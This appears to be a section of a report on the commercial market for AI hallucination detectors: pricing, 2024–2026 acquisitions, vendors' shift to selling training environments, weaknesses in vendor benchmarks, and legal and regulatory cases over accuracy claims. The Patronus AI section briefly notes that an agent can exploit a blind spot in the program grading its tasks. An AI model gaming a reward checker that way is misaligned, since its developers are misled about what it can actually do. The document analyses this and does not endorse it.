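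Specialists can charge far more than cloud providers. When Patronus AI opened its checks to all developers in 2024, the smaller ones cost $10 per 1,000 calls. AWS's grounding check cost $0.10 per 1,000 text units that year, where a unit is up to 1,000 characters of source, question and answer combined. For the support assistant in the earlier example, which gives 10,000 answers a day, Patronus's checks would have cost $100 a day and AWS's $4, assuming each check covered 4,000 characters. Using GPT-6 Astra, a general model, as a judge would cost about $89 a day at the 2026 price that Do Rosario and Atef give, assuming one claim per answer.

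Even $100 a day is little compared with the $5,000 a day that errors cost without a detector in that invented example, so a more accurate specialist could easily be worth the extra money. But the customer has to measure the difference in accuracy to know that, and the cloud provider's check is already on the same bill as the model.

### Why companies buy them

Sellers most often cite a case over a very small sum. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

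Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but the ruling made it hard for a company to argue that it is not responsible for its chatbot's mistakes. A detector would probably have caught the error, because the chatbot's answer contradicted a document the airline had already published.

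An Australian government department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. After the report came out in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. Checking that each reference existed would have exposed many of the errors without any language model.

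Luo and Rossignol describe a project at the MIT Sloan School of Management to build an automatic hallucination detector for McKinsey, which wanted to avoid the errors that the media had found in other firms' reports. The detector would work alongside human reviewers. One example shows how hard it is to define a hallucination. The project classes the AI output "Profit grew 12% in FY24" as a hallucination when the source is "Revenue grew 12% in FY24; profit margin was flat". But if revenue grew by 12% and the margin stayed the same, profit also grew by 12%, so the output is a correct inference of a kind that consultants routinely make.

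Most AI mistakes never reach a court or a newspaper. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* quotes Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, on two of them. At one company, a model filled gaps in financial reports with invented numbers, and executives used the reports to make investment decisions. At another, a model kept recommending a competitor's products to customers. Volk also mentions agents that exchange endless messages and run up large bills while accomplishing little. A hallucination detector would not prevent those bills, which is one reason companies often prefer to buy checks as part of a broader monitoring product.

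### Security firms buy first

Computer security companies made the first wave of acquisitions. In 2024, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested models and filtered their inputs and outputs. Between April and September 2025, Palo Alto Networks announced a deal to buy Protect AI, SentinelOne to buy Prompt Security, CrowdStrike to buy Pangea, Check Point to buy Lakera and F5 to buy CalypsoAI. F5 said it was paying $180 million.

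These buyers already had software on their customers' networks and computers, and the customers' employees had begun to paste company data into chatbots. A filter for prompts and answers fitted easily into the buyers' existing products. They had less use for tools that check whether an answer is true, and most of those went to a different kind of buyer.

### Monitoring firms buy the specialists

Companies such as Splunk, Dynatrace and Datadog sell observability software, which records whether a customer's computer systems are running, how fast they respond and where errors occur. These records can show no problems while an AI system is giving wrong answers. Jason Lopatecki, co-founder of the start-up Arize, said AI teams needed to know their agents were "actually working correctly, not just running" (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*).

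Dynatrace announced in August 2026 that it would buy Arize for about $915 million. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reported on 2 October that the purchase was complete. Around $815 million of the price was cash, and the rest was mainly shares for Arize employees who moved to Dynatrace. Both founders agreed to join, and one of them, Lopatecki, reports directly to Dynatrace's chief executive. Arize's product measures hallucination rates and the correctness of answers, but it also tracks each step an agent takes and shows where the agent is slow or fails, so the price is a poor measure of what a hallucination detector alone is worth.

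Cisco, which owns Splunk, bought Galileo, the maker of the small judge model Luna-2, for an undisclosed sum. Splunk now sells Galileo's product as Splunk Agent Observability. Its functions include testing agents, tracking their costs and blocking actions in real time.

Whether customers gain from such an acquisition depends on how well the acquiring company combines the products. Steve Koelpin, who is responsible for AI monitoring at a very large American company, told TechTarget that "the acquisitions that work are the ones that disappear into the platform". Otherwise the customer gets one more dashboard, and it is unclear who inside the company should monitor it. At Koelpin's company the general monitoring team does, but Volk says that traditional IT staff, who are usually responsible for handling faults like these, often don't know where to begin.

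Some buyers came from other parts of the software industry. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office workflows, bought Traceloop, and the data company Snowflake bought Observe. In January 2026, the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse, an open-source tool for recording and grading traces. The table shows what five of the year's other buyers wanted.

| Company | Buyer | Date in 2026 | What the buyer uses it for |
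|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | Handshake | January | Research on training data for AI laboratories |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March (agreed) | Tests inside OpenAI's platform for business agents |
| Galileo | Cisco | Completed by the summer | Splunk's monitoring products |
| Arize | Dynatrace | August (announced) | Dynatrace's monitoring products |
| Haize Labs | Beacon | September | AI for the software companies that Beacon owns |

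### A tester owned by a model developer

Promptfoo makes free software that tests AI applications before release, partly by attacking them. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company and build the tests into Frontier, its platform for creating and running business agents. The tests check for prompt injection, data leaks, misuse of tools and behaviour that breaks a company's policy. According to OpenAI, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies already used Promptfoo.

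OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* cites a PitchBook valuation of $119 million after the company raised $22 million in 2025. Other reports put the valuation at $86 million. The gap is larger than the amount raised, so including the new money in only one figure would not fully explain it.

The deal makes testing easier for businesses that build agents on Frontier and gives them one less reason to pay another company for it. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told Security Boulevard that companies already require such tests before they give agents access to live systems, and that platforms without them will lose sales.

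The deal is more awkward for a customer who used Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's, since OpenAI will now own the tool used to compare them. OpenAI has promised to continue the open-source project, which helps because anyone can inspect the code and run an older copy. It is still sensible for such a customer to keep its test cases and labels outside the tool.

### Haize Labs and the campgrounds

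Leonard Tang started Haize Labs in 2024. The company worked for AI laboratories, attacking their models to find weaknesses, and sold large businesses a platform for testing and monitoring. Beacon, a Toronto holding company, announced on 17 September 2026 that it had bought Haize Labs, which now works for Beacon alone. Beacon did not give a price. It owns 45 software companies, whose customers range "from campgrounds to construction companies", as Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*.

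The team is now Beacon's applied AI research group, and Tang leads development of an AI system for use across those 45 companies. Tang's explanation is that large corporations will get plenty of AI anyway, but making it useful to everyone else is harder. This may be partly right, since a firm that makes software for campgrounds is unlikely to hire its own AI testing specialists, and a holding company can spread the cost of one team over all its businesses. For anyone outside Beacon, though, the sale may mean one fewer independent supplier.

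### What a sale means for existing customers

Customers who build a product around a detector can lose the detector when its seller is sold or changes its plans. For example, when Cleanlab was sold, Northcutt (2026) promised in *Letter from the CEO*, addressed to users, customers and investors, that the company's free package for finding errors in datasets would remain open source, under a more permissive licence. Business customers got no comparable promise about the products they paid for. Northcutt wrote that the team would now tackle unreliable AI "upstream", by improving the data that laboratories train on.

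A customer who replaces a detector has to set a new threshold and test the replacement on labelled answers, and may also have trouble moving stored records. LangSmith lets customers on some plans export their activity logs in bulk, but a team that leaves would still have to transfer its tests and rebuild its access rules, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. A team that has kept a few hundred labelled answers in an ordinary file can change supplier in days, and can also use those answers to check whether the new owner has changed the model without announcing it.

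Because their weights are open, the Lynx models and the free version of HHEM will keep working on a customer's own computers whatever their makers do, although the models may stop receiving updates.

### Companies that remain independent

LangChain has grown without being acquired so far. Harrison Chase released it as a free package in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it became a company early the next year. The company released a test version of LangSmith in July 2023. In October 2025, it raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goldman, 2025, *Early AI darling LangChain is now a unicorn*).

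On 13 November 2026 LangChain (2026) announced that it had raised another $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, in a round led by CapitalG, bringing its total funding to $460 million. CapitalG is a growth fund of Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google sells competing tools. LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations use LangSmith, including Nvidia, Toyota and Salesforce. One customer, Clay, uses it to monitor hundreds of millions of agent runs every month.

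The valuation equals about $430,000 per organisation. At the 2025 price, a customer with 100 accounts would pay about $47,000 a year before usage charges, so the investors must expect far more usage, many more customers or both. LangChain has not published its revenue. Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026), an analysis from an investment newsletter, argues that the free library brings in customers but LangSmith will have to justify its price against tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft.

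LangChain's main answer is that customers should be free to change models. A company that uses models from three developers may not want three sets of monitoring tools, or want one developer to grade the others' models. LangChain has also expanded well beyond checking, and since August 2026 it has run agents for its customers on its own infrastructure. The November press release presents LangSmith as a way for businesses to control their own AI. "The agent's behavior is the hard part to control," Chase said in an interview quoted in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG* (Dina, 2026).

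New companies are still entering the market. Resect AI, based in Washougal, Washington, launched on 3 September 2026 with $25 million and about 30 employees. It plans to read a model's internal activity while the model generates text, and to change that activity before a hallucination appears. GeekWire reports that the company hopes to sell to publishers, banks, hospitals and schools, and that the system will also keep records for auditors.

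Resect AI has little to be judged by yet. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026), the company did not name its investors, and its public code repository was empty at launch. It had released two fact-checking models, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, both built on Alibaba's Qwen3. They were tested on a benchmark of claims and documents, which is a task for checkers that read finished text, so they do not demonstrate the technology Resect AI means to sell. The company mentions the open models DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, but a customer of a closed model could use the method only if the model's developer agreed.

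Other start-ups have chosen a narrower market. Coval, which tests voice agents by simulating callers, recently raised $28 million.

### How a test becomes a training environment

The largest change among these companies has been a move from selling checks to businesses that use AI to selling training material to the laboratories that make it. The two products are similar. To test an agent, a company needs a task, a copy of the software the agent will work in, and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. The test becomes a training environment if a laboratory can run it thousands of times and use the results as rewards.

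Halluminate, a start-up that sells simulated environments for AI agents, launched publicly in August 2025. Its co-founder Jerry Wu, writing as wujerry2000, described an example in the company's *Launch HN* post. An agent has to book a flight from San Francisco to New York on an imitation booking site, clicking through it as a person would. A program called a verifier then compares the booked flight with the request and returns a verdict.

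An imitation site works better for this than a real one. If the task is to find the cheapest return flight from Bologna to Dushanbe on given dates, the answer on a real site changes from day to day, whereas Halluminate sets the prices on the imitation and so knows the answer. The imitation also runs offline on the laboratory's computers, and the verifier can read the booking from the site's internal data instead of guessing it from the screen. Wu wrote that one customer's agent became about 20% better at picking dates after training on the imitation.

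Building a good imitation takes a lot of work, because even small differences from the real thing affect what the agent learns. When a real site changes its design, the copy becomes outdated. Wu argued that laboratories would buy some environments instead of building them all, since several laboratories can use the same one.

Halluminate's first product seems to have been broader than hallucination detection. In an early interview with the newsletter Cerebral Valley, a founder described the company as a testing and evaluation layer for AI agents. Wu's launch post also mentions building tests for companies whose agents use browsers and computers, and says the problems they ran into there led to the new product. Wu confirmed that the name Halluminate came from "illuminate" and "hallucinations", an early idea. The company is therefore an example of the move from testing to training, but not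 clearly a former seller of hallucination detectors.

Halluminate now concentrates on finance and consulting, according to its page on the jobs site Simplify. Its main benchmark has 88 problems about the checks that a buyer makes before acquiring a company. Experts wrote the tasks, and the problems come from real private transactions with the names removed, according to AI Engineer, a directory of organisations in the field.

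### Patronus AI

Anand Kannappan and Rebecca Qian, both former AI researchers at Meta, launched Patronus AI in September 2023 to help businesses find hallucinations and unsafe content. The company became known for FinanceBench, a set of financial questions, then for Lynx in 2024 and the trace checker Percival in 2025.

Patronus AI's next main product was a line of training environments for AI agents, which it introduced with a design called Generative Simulators. The software writes new tasks and changes the conditions as an agent improves, so that the work is neither too easy nor too hard to learn from. The company told VentureBeat that training in its environments had raised the rate at which agents complete tasks by 10% to 20% in fields such as software engineering, customer service and financial analysis.

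Qian gave a technical reason for the change. Developers' move towards reinforcement learning had removed much of the distinction between training a model and testing it: "Benchmarks have become environments." She also argued that changing tasks make it harder for agents to cheat. That is plausible for tricks that work in only one task, but if the program that grades all the tasks has a blind spot, an agent can exploit it in every new task, as it can with any detector used as a reward.

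Kannappan gave a commercial reason. He told VentureBeat that the environments had changed whom the company sells to, letting it "move higher up the stack", and were largely why revenue had grown fifteenfold that year. He declined to give the revenue figure.

In June 2026 Patronus AI raised $50 million, bringing its total funding to $70 million. The company's *Announcing Our $50M Series B* names Greenfield Partners as the lead investor, with Datadog and Samsung among the others. It also describes a new kind of simulator, for which the company trains a model to predict how a program would respond to an agent's actions, instead of running a copy of the program. This could make new environments much quicker to build, but a wrong prediction would teach the agent something false about the software. In the company's own comparison with two leading general models, its model did best on coding, dialogue,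 research and general tool use, but worst on graphical interfaces.

Press coverage of the round again reported fifteenfold growth, this time "over the past year". Kannappan had used the same figure before the round, so it may be an old number repeated. It also means little without a starting point, since growth from $200,000 to $3 million is fifteenfold too. The Next Web's *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (2026) quotes Glenn Solomon of Notable Capital, an investor in Patronus AI, as saying that virtually every frontier laboratory is now a customer. The article includes no statement from any of the laboratories.

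Patronus AI sees the AI labs' own testing teams as its main competition. Its simulated worlds so far cover software engineering and finance, where a program can immediately check whether code runs or figures add up. Kannappan would like to extend them to work that is harder to check and to tasks that last up to ten weeks. The company will need detectors that do more than compare results, so its early experience with detectors should still be useful.

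### Cleanlab and the data suppliers

Part of Cleanlab's work had always involved training data. Three computer scientists with doctorates from MIT founded the company in 2021, and its free package finds wrong labels in datasets. TLM, the detector that combines several signs of a model's uncertainty, came later. When Handshake bought Cleanlab in January 2026, the team returned to working on training data. Northcutt's letter describes the team's "singular focus" as producing the best data for training frontier models.

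Handshake began as a careers network for students. Other suppliers of training data were using it to find people to write and label examples, according to Northcutt, so Handshake started supplying AI labs itself and reached a revenue rate of $100 million a year within seven months. According to Sacra's investor research report *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, data labelling rose from 29% of Handshake's revenue to 86% in eight months, while its original recruiting business shrank by 15% over a year.

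Sacra attributes the purchase to how easily laboratories and workers can switch between labelling services, which are much alike. A company that also builds tests and training environments is harder to replace. Cleanlab's researchers knew how to find bad labels and score answers, which is useful for building both. Sacra sees the same strategy at Mercor and Surge, two other large suppliers of human-made data.

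Mercor's revenue gives an idea of how much the laboratories spend. Its annual revenue, projected from recent sales, doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months, according to its chief executive (quoted in Lazarus, 2026). Mercor presumably passes much of that money on to the experts who do the work, but no seller of hallucination detectors has reported anywhere near as much revenue.

### Why the companies changed course

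The best-supported explanation is that the customers are richer. Kannappan attributes most of Patronus AI's growth to environments, and the change in Handshake's revenue shows how quickly laboratories' spending can change a supplier's business. A laboratory training an agent constantly needs new tasks, because the agent soon masters the old ones. A business that has chosen a detector for its support assistant may need little more than the same check for years, at a falling price.

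The new market has its own risks. There are only a few frontier laboratories, so losing one could cost a supplier a large part of its revenue. The laboratories also have their own teams for this work, as Kannappan and Wu both acknowledge. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta have released software or research for reinforcement learning with agents, some of it free. Patronus AI replies that no laboratory can build realistic tasks for every industry by itself. That seems right for now, but in 2023 someone could have made the same argument about cloud providers building good hallucination checks for every industry.

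Cheap bundled checks probably had the same effect, though the evidence is less direct, since neither Kannappan's interview nor Northcutt's letter mentions them as a reason. It is difficult to charge $10 for something that a customer's cloud provider sells for 40 cents, and OpenAI's plans for Promptfoo will make testing a standard part of another large platform. Dynatrace spent $915 million on Arize and investors put $300 million into LangChain, which suggests that they expect businesses to keep paying for such tools. But a detector has become hard to sell on its own, without the traces, dashboards and cost reports that come with it in a monitoring product.

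The remaining explanation is that models have improved so much that fewer customers need a detector. In his letter, Northcutt takes the opposite view, that reliability is still the biggest problem for businesses that use AI and is "only getting worse". He had an interest in saying so, but less than before, since he was leaving that market. *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla* (Dina, 2026) also reports that investors valued the start-up, which is building AI meant not to hallucinate, at $750 million. Its customers would have little reason to pay for that if ordinary models had already stopped hallucinating.

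However, better models do weaken the case for some detectors. In the earlier example, a support assistant whose hallucinations had fallen by 90% was cheaper to run without a guardrail. Better models also take on longer tasks, in which serious mistakes are more likely to be wrong actions than wrong sentences. A company that can recognise such mistakes can sell monitoring to businesses or training environments to AI laboratories, and the laboratories currently seem to be in more of a hurry to buy.

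## Judging a vendor's accuracy claims

Buyers can find several comparisons of detectors, but companies with something to sell ran most of them. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tests the company's own tool and six others on questions about medicines. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks five tools, including its own. Cleanlab's *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* compares TLM with four other methods. Shelf, which sells software for managing the documents that AI systems answer from, tests only Microsoft's grounding check in *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*.

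| Publisher | Test set | Tools | Publisher's own tool | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 483 answers about medicines | 7 | 94.4% accuracy | 53.6% to 62.3% |
| Guardrails AI | 693 examples of seven kinds of error | 5 | Score of 0.77 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Cleanlab | Six question-answering datasets | 5 | In the top two on all six | An LLM judge or Prometheus, a trained judge, took the other place |
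| Shelf | 1,000 answers, 250 of them wrong | 1 | None entered | Precision 0.73, recall 0.35 |

Every company that entered its own tool came first or close to it. The details of the tests suggest reasons for this besides the quality of the detectors.

### A score of 94%

Blue Guardrails collected 69 questions health professionals had sent to drug information centres. Seven models answered each question using European Medicines Agency documents, and people marked the unsupported words in the answers. According to Blue Guardrails, flagging every answer would give an accuracy of about 45%, so about 45% of the answers contained a hallucination. A program that flagged nothing would therefore be about 55% accurate, which is higher than the 53.6% that Vectara's HHEM scored.

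This result does not show that HHEM is worse than useless, because Blue Guardrails picked the threshold on HHEM's score that gave the highest F1, then reported accuracy. On these answers, flagging everything has an F1 of about 0.62 and an accuracy of 45%, while flagging nothing has an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 55%, so choosing the threshold by F1 tends to flag too many answers. With a threshold chosen for accuracy, HHEM would have scored at least 55%.

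A better threshold would probably not close a gap of more than 30 points. The winning tool, made by Blue Guardrails, is an agent that checks answers with a language model, an approach that may work better on long regulatory documents. But Blue Guardrails also built the benchmark, so it probably used the same definition of hallucination for the tool and the labels. The tool had an F1 of 92.3% for finding the hallucinated passages, compared with 22% to 24% for three competitors. Such close agreement with the labels on where errors start and end suggests that the tool follows the labellers' conventions, which a customer might not share.

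Microsoft's check could not handle source texts longer than 55,000 characters, so it ran on only 294 of the answers. That makes its score hard to compare with the others, but the limit is useful to know for anyone with long documents.

### What vendors' tests can still teach

In the Guardrails AI index, the company's own tool scored 0.766 and MiniCheck scored 0.752, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The index lists a delay of 0.55 milliseconds for Vectara's HHEM, but Vectara reports 0.6 seconds for a long text, so the index's unit should probably be seconds. If so, a buyer who trusted the index would expect checks to run a thousand times faster than they do.

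Cleanlab counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination. This suits TLM better than HHEM and Lynx, which check only whether an answer agrees with the source. Cleanlab also used only four of the six parts of HaluBench, because it found many wrong labels in the other two. The reason may be sound, but one of the excluded parts was RAGTruth, the only part with naturally occurring mistakes.

Readers can also easily miss who ran this test. The version on Cleanlab's website lists Cleanlab's Jonas Mueller as a co-author. The research paper version, also called *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, lists only Ashish Sardana of San Jose State University, although its code link leads to Cleanlab.

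Shelf created 250 wrong answers by shuffling correct ones among the questions. Microsoft's check flagged 88 of them, along with 33 of the 750 answers left in place. Shelf compares the resulting F1 of 0.47 with published scores of 0.63 and 0.79 for other detectors on RAGTruth. The comparison means little, because flagging everything would score 0.40 on Shelf's data and about 0.60 on RAGTruth. The recall of 35% is more worrying, since an answer to a different question should be easy to catch. However, answers in this kind of dataset are often just a name or a number, so a grounding check has little text to evaluate.

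A vendor gains little from how it ranks its competitors against each other, so that ranking deserves more trust than the vendor's own place. The ranking still changes with the test data. Google's check came last in the Guardrails AI index but beat HHEM in Blue Guardrails' test. MiniCheck was a close second in the index but not much better than guessing on the medical answers. Published code is also useful, because a buyer can rerun the test on other answers. Cleanlab released its code and prompts.

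Tests by parties that don't sell a detector are rare. Ermut reports one in *AI Hallucination Detection Tools*, from June 2026, by the analyst site AIMultiple. It used 50 facts, each with a correct answer and an invented one. For example, the invented answer for the head office of the hotel company Oberoi was Mumbai instead of Delhi.

| Tool | Accuracy | Hallucinations caught, of 50 | Good answers flagged, of 50 |
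|---|---|---|---|
| W&B Weave | 91% | 43 | 2 |
| Arize Phoenix | 90% | 42 | 2 |
| Comet Opik | 72% | 22 | 0 |

Weave beat Phoenix by a single answer, so the test doesn't show which is better. Opik missed far more bad answers. It flagged no good ones, but its true false positive rate could still be about 6%. Ermut suggests that Opik is deliberately cautious, but all three tools use a language model as a judge, so the choice of judge model could also explain some of the difference. The invented answers resemble those in HaluEval, and half of all cases were failures, so even a neutral tester's scores can overstate how well a tool would work in a real product.

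### Legal research tools and the Stanford study

Outsiders have tested some question-answering products more thoroughly than they have tested commercial detectors. LexisNexis launched its research assistant Lexis+ AI in 2023, promising "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In early 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw assistant "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford, tested both assistants and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI.

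The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that varies by place or had recently changed, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its point. Another labeller, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them (kappa 0.77).

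| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 17% |

Incomplete answers are refusals and answers without citations. Among the remaining answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's and nearly half of each Thomson Reuters tool's were hallucinations. GPT-4, answering from memory, hallucinated more often overall than any of the three tools. But when the two Thomson Reuters tools did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

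LexisNexis's promise was true in a narrow sense, because the links led to real documents. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case decided by another judge. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still meet this standard.

The study's first version, from May 2024, did not cover the Westlaw assistant. Thomson Reuters had refused several requests for access, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Critics questioned the study's methods and fairness, and Stanford agreed to extend it, as LawSites reports in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The team then tested the Westlaw assistant, which hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools.

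Thomson Reuters replied that the assistant was about 90% accurate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024). Different questions and grading may explain part of the gap. The Stanford team designed its questions to find errors that RAG does not prevent, so its rates do not represent ordinary use. It also counted a whole answer as hallucinated if one detail was false, which hurt the Westlaw assistant because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. But bar exam questions and other general research questions also produced many hallucinations, so the difficult questions can't be the whole explanation. A buyer would need Thomson Reuters' questions and grading rules to settle the matter.

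### How the promises changed

Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of court cases involving invented material, compared old and new versions of legal vendors' web pages in 2026. The results are in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. LexisNexis had published a post called "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". It has since changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title and removed the opening paragraph containing the original promise, but the old wording remains in the page's address and in the Australian version. A lawyer who had quoted that promise to a court to explain a faulty filing was fined $3,500.

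Other vendors made their claims more cautious. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters later promised only to reduce hallucinations and told users to check everything. vLex replaced a passage about "safeguarding against hallucination" with the advice "trust but verify". Charlotin found little evidence that Harvey had promised perfection. Harvey published a hallucination benchmark in October 2024.

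Charlotin had expected worse, and concludes that the main vendors were somewhat more cautious than their reputation suggested, though most still claimed too much. The record covers only written marketing, and sales staff may have promised more. Charlotin also warns on LLRX that the Stanford rates are out of date and that nobody should use them against today's tools. That seems right, since the tests date from spring 2024, but the study's definitions and procedure are still a good model for a new test.

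### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product. The state's attorney general investigated and alleged that the company's accuracy claims were probably wrong and might have deceived the hospitals. The attorney general announced a settlement in September 2024.

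If the rate refers to errors per summary, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a critical error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. The rate also leaves out every error that the company classed as less serious than critical.

Pieces paid no penalty. For five years, whenever it advertises a figure of this kind, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) notes that the company can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and risks. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and says it reported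 its rate accurately under a severity scale developed for the purpose, because the industry has no common one. The settlement did not establish the real rate.

The closest later case concerns a different kind of detector, a Workado tool for recognising AI-written text that was sold as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it 53% accurate on general text, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Workado had trained the tool only for academic writing. Under the final order of August 2025, Workado can't advertise its accuracy without reliable evidence, and must keep that evidence and report to the FTC every year for four years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*.

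The FTC also acts on false AI claims made to businesses, according to DLA Piper (2026). This matters because most buyers of detectors are businesses. More recently, in October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), but the suits concern ChatGPT's safety, not a published error rate.

### Questions for a vendor

Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Stanford study, told Lerner, a Law360 Pulse reporter, that law firms should use their purchasing power to make vendors publish benchmark results. Buyers of detectors can do the same and ask for more detail than a public benchmark provides.

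| Question | An answer that should count | An answer that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data did you test on? | Yours, drawn at random from your logs | A benchmark we built, or one we trained on |
| What counts as a failure? | Written rules, with the rate for every level of severity | "Hallucinations", or only the critical ones |
| What share of the test outputs were failures? | The share, plus recall and the false positive rate | A single accuracy or F1 score |
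| Who chose the threshold, and when? | We fixed it before the test, and you would use the same one | We picked the best one for each test set |
| Who labelled the outputs? | People outside the company, with a figure for their agreement | Our own staff, or our own detector |
| How many failures did the test include? | A few hundred | A percentage without a count |
| Which version did you test? | The one you would get, and we announce changes | An earlier or larger one |

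The share of wrong answers in a vendor's test data is worth asking for because precision depends on it. Shelf measured 73% precision for Microsoft's check, but with the same recall and false positive rate, that would fall to about 30% in a product where 5% of answers are wrong.

A vendor may have a good reason not to disclose its test data, such as a customer's privacy. It can instead offer a trial on the buyer's own labelled answers, or an independent auditor's report, as the Texas settlement allows. In a trial, the buyer should withhold the labels until the vendor has returned its verdicts.

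Finally, a buyer can ask what the vendor will pay if the detector performs worse than promised. A useful warranty names the measure, the threshold, the sampling method and the remedy. A buyer can enforce a guarantee of "at least 75% recall on a random sample of your answers, labelled by an agreed third party, every quarter", but not a claim of "industry-leading accuracy".

The remedy is often worth less than it seems. In the earlier example of a support assistant, the detector's mistakes cost $1,950 a day. If the detector costs $100 a day, a full refund would cover about 5% of that loss. A buyer who wants more protection can ask for a higher limit on damages or for insurance. With insurance, the buyer should check whether the policy covers the buyer's own losses or only claims against the vendor, whether it excludes errors by AI systems, and how much it pays in total. An insurer that covers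 missed hallucinations has its own money at stake, so it is worth asking for the results of any test it ran before setting the price.
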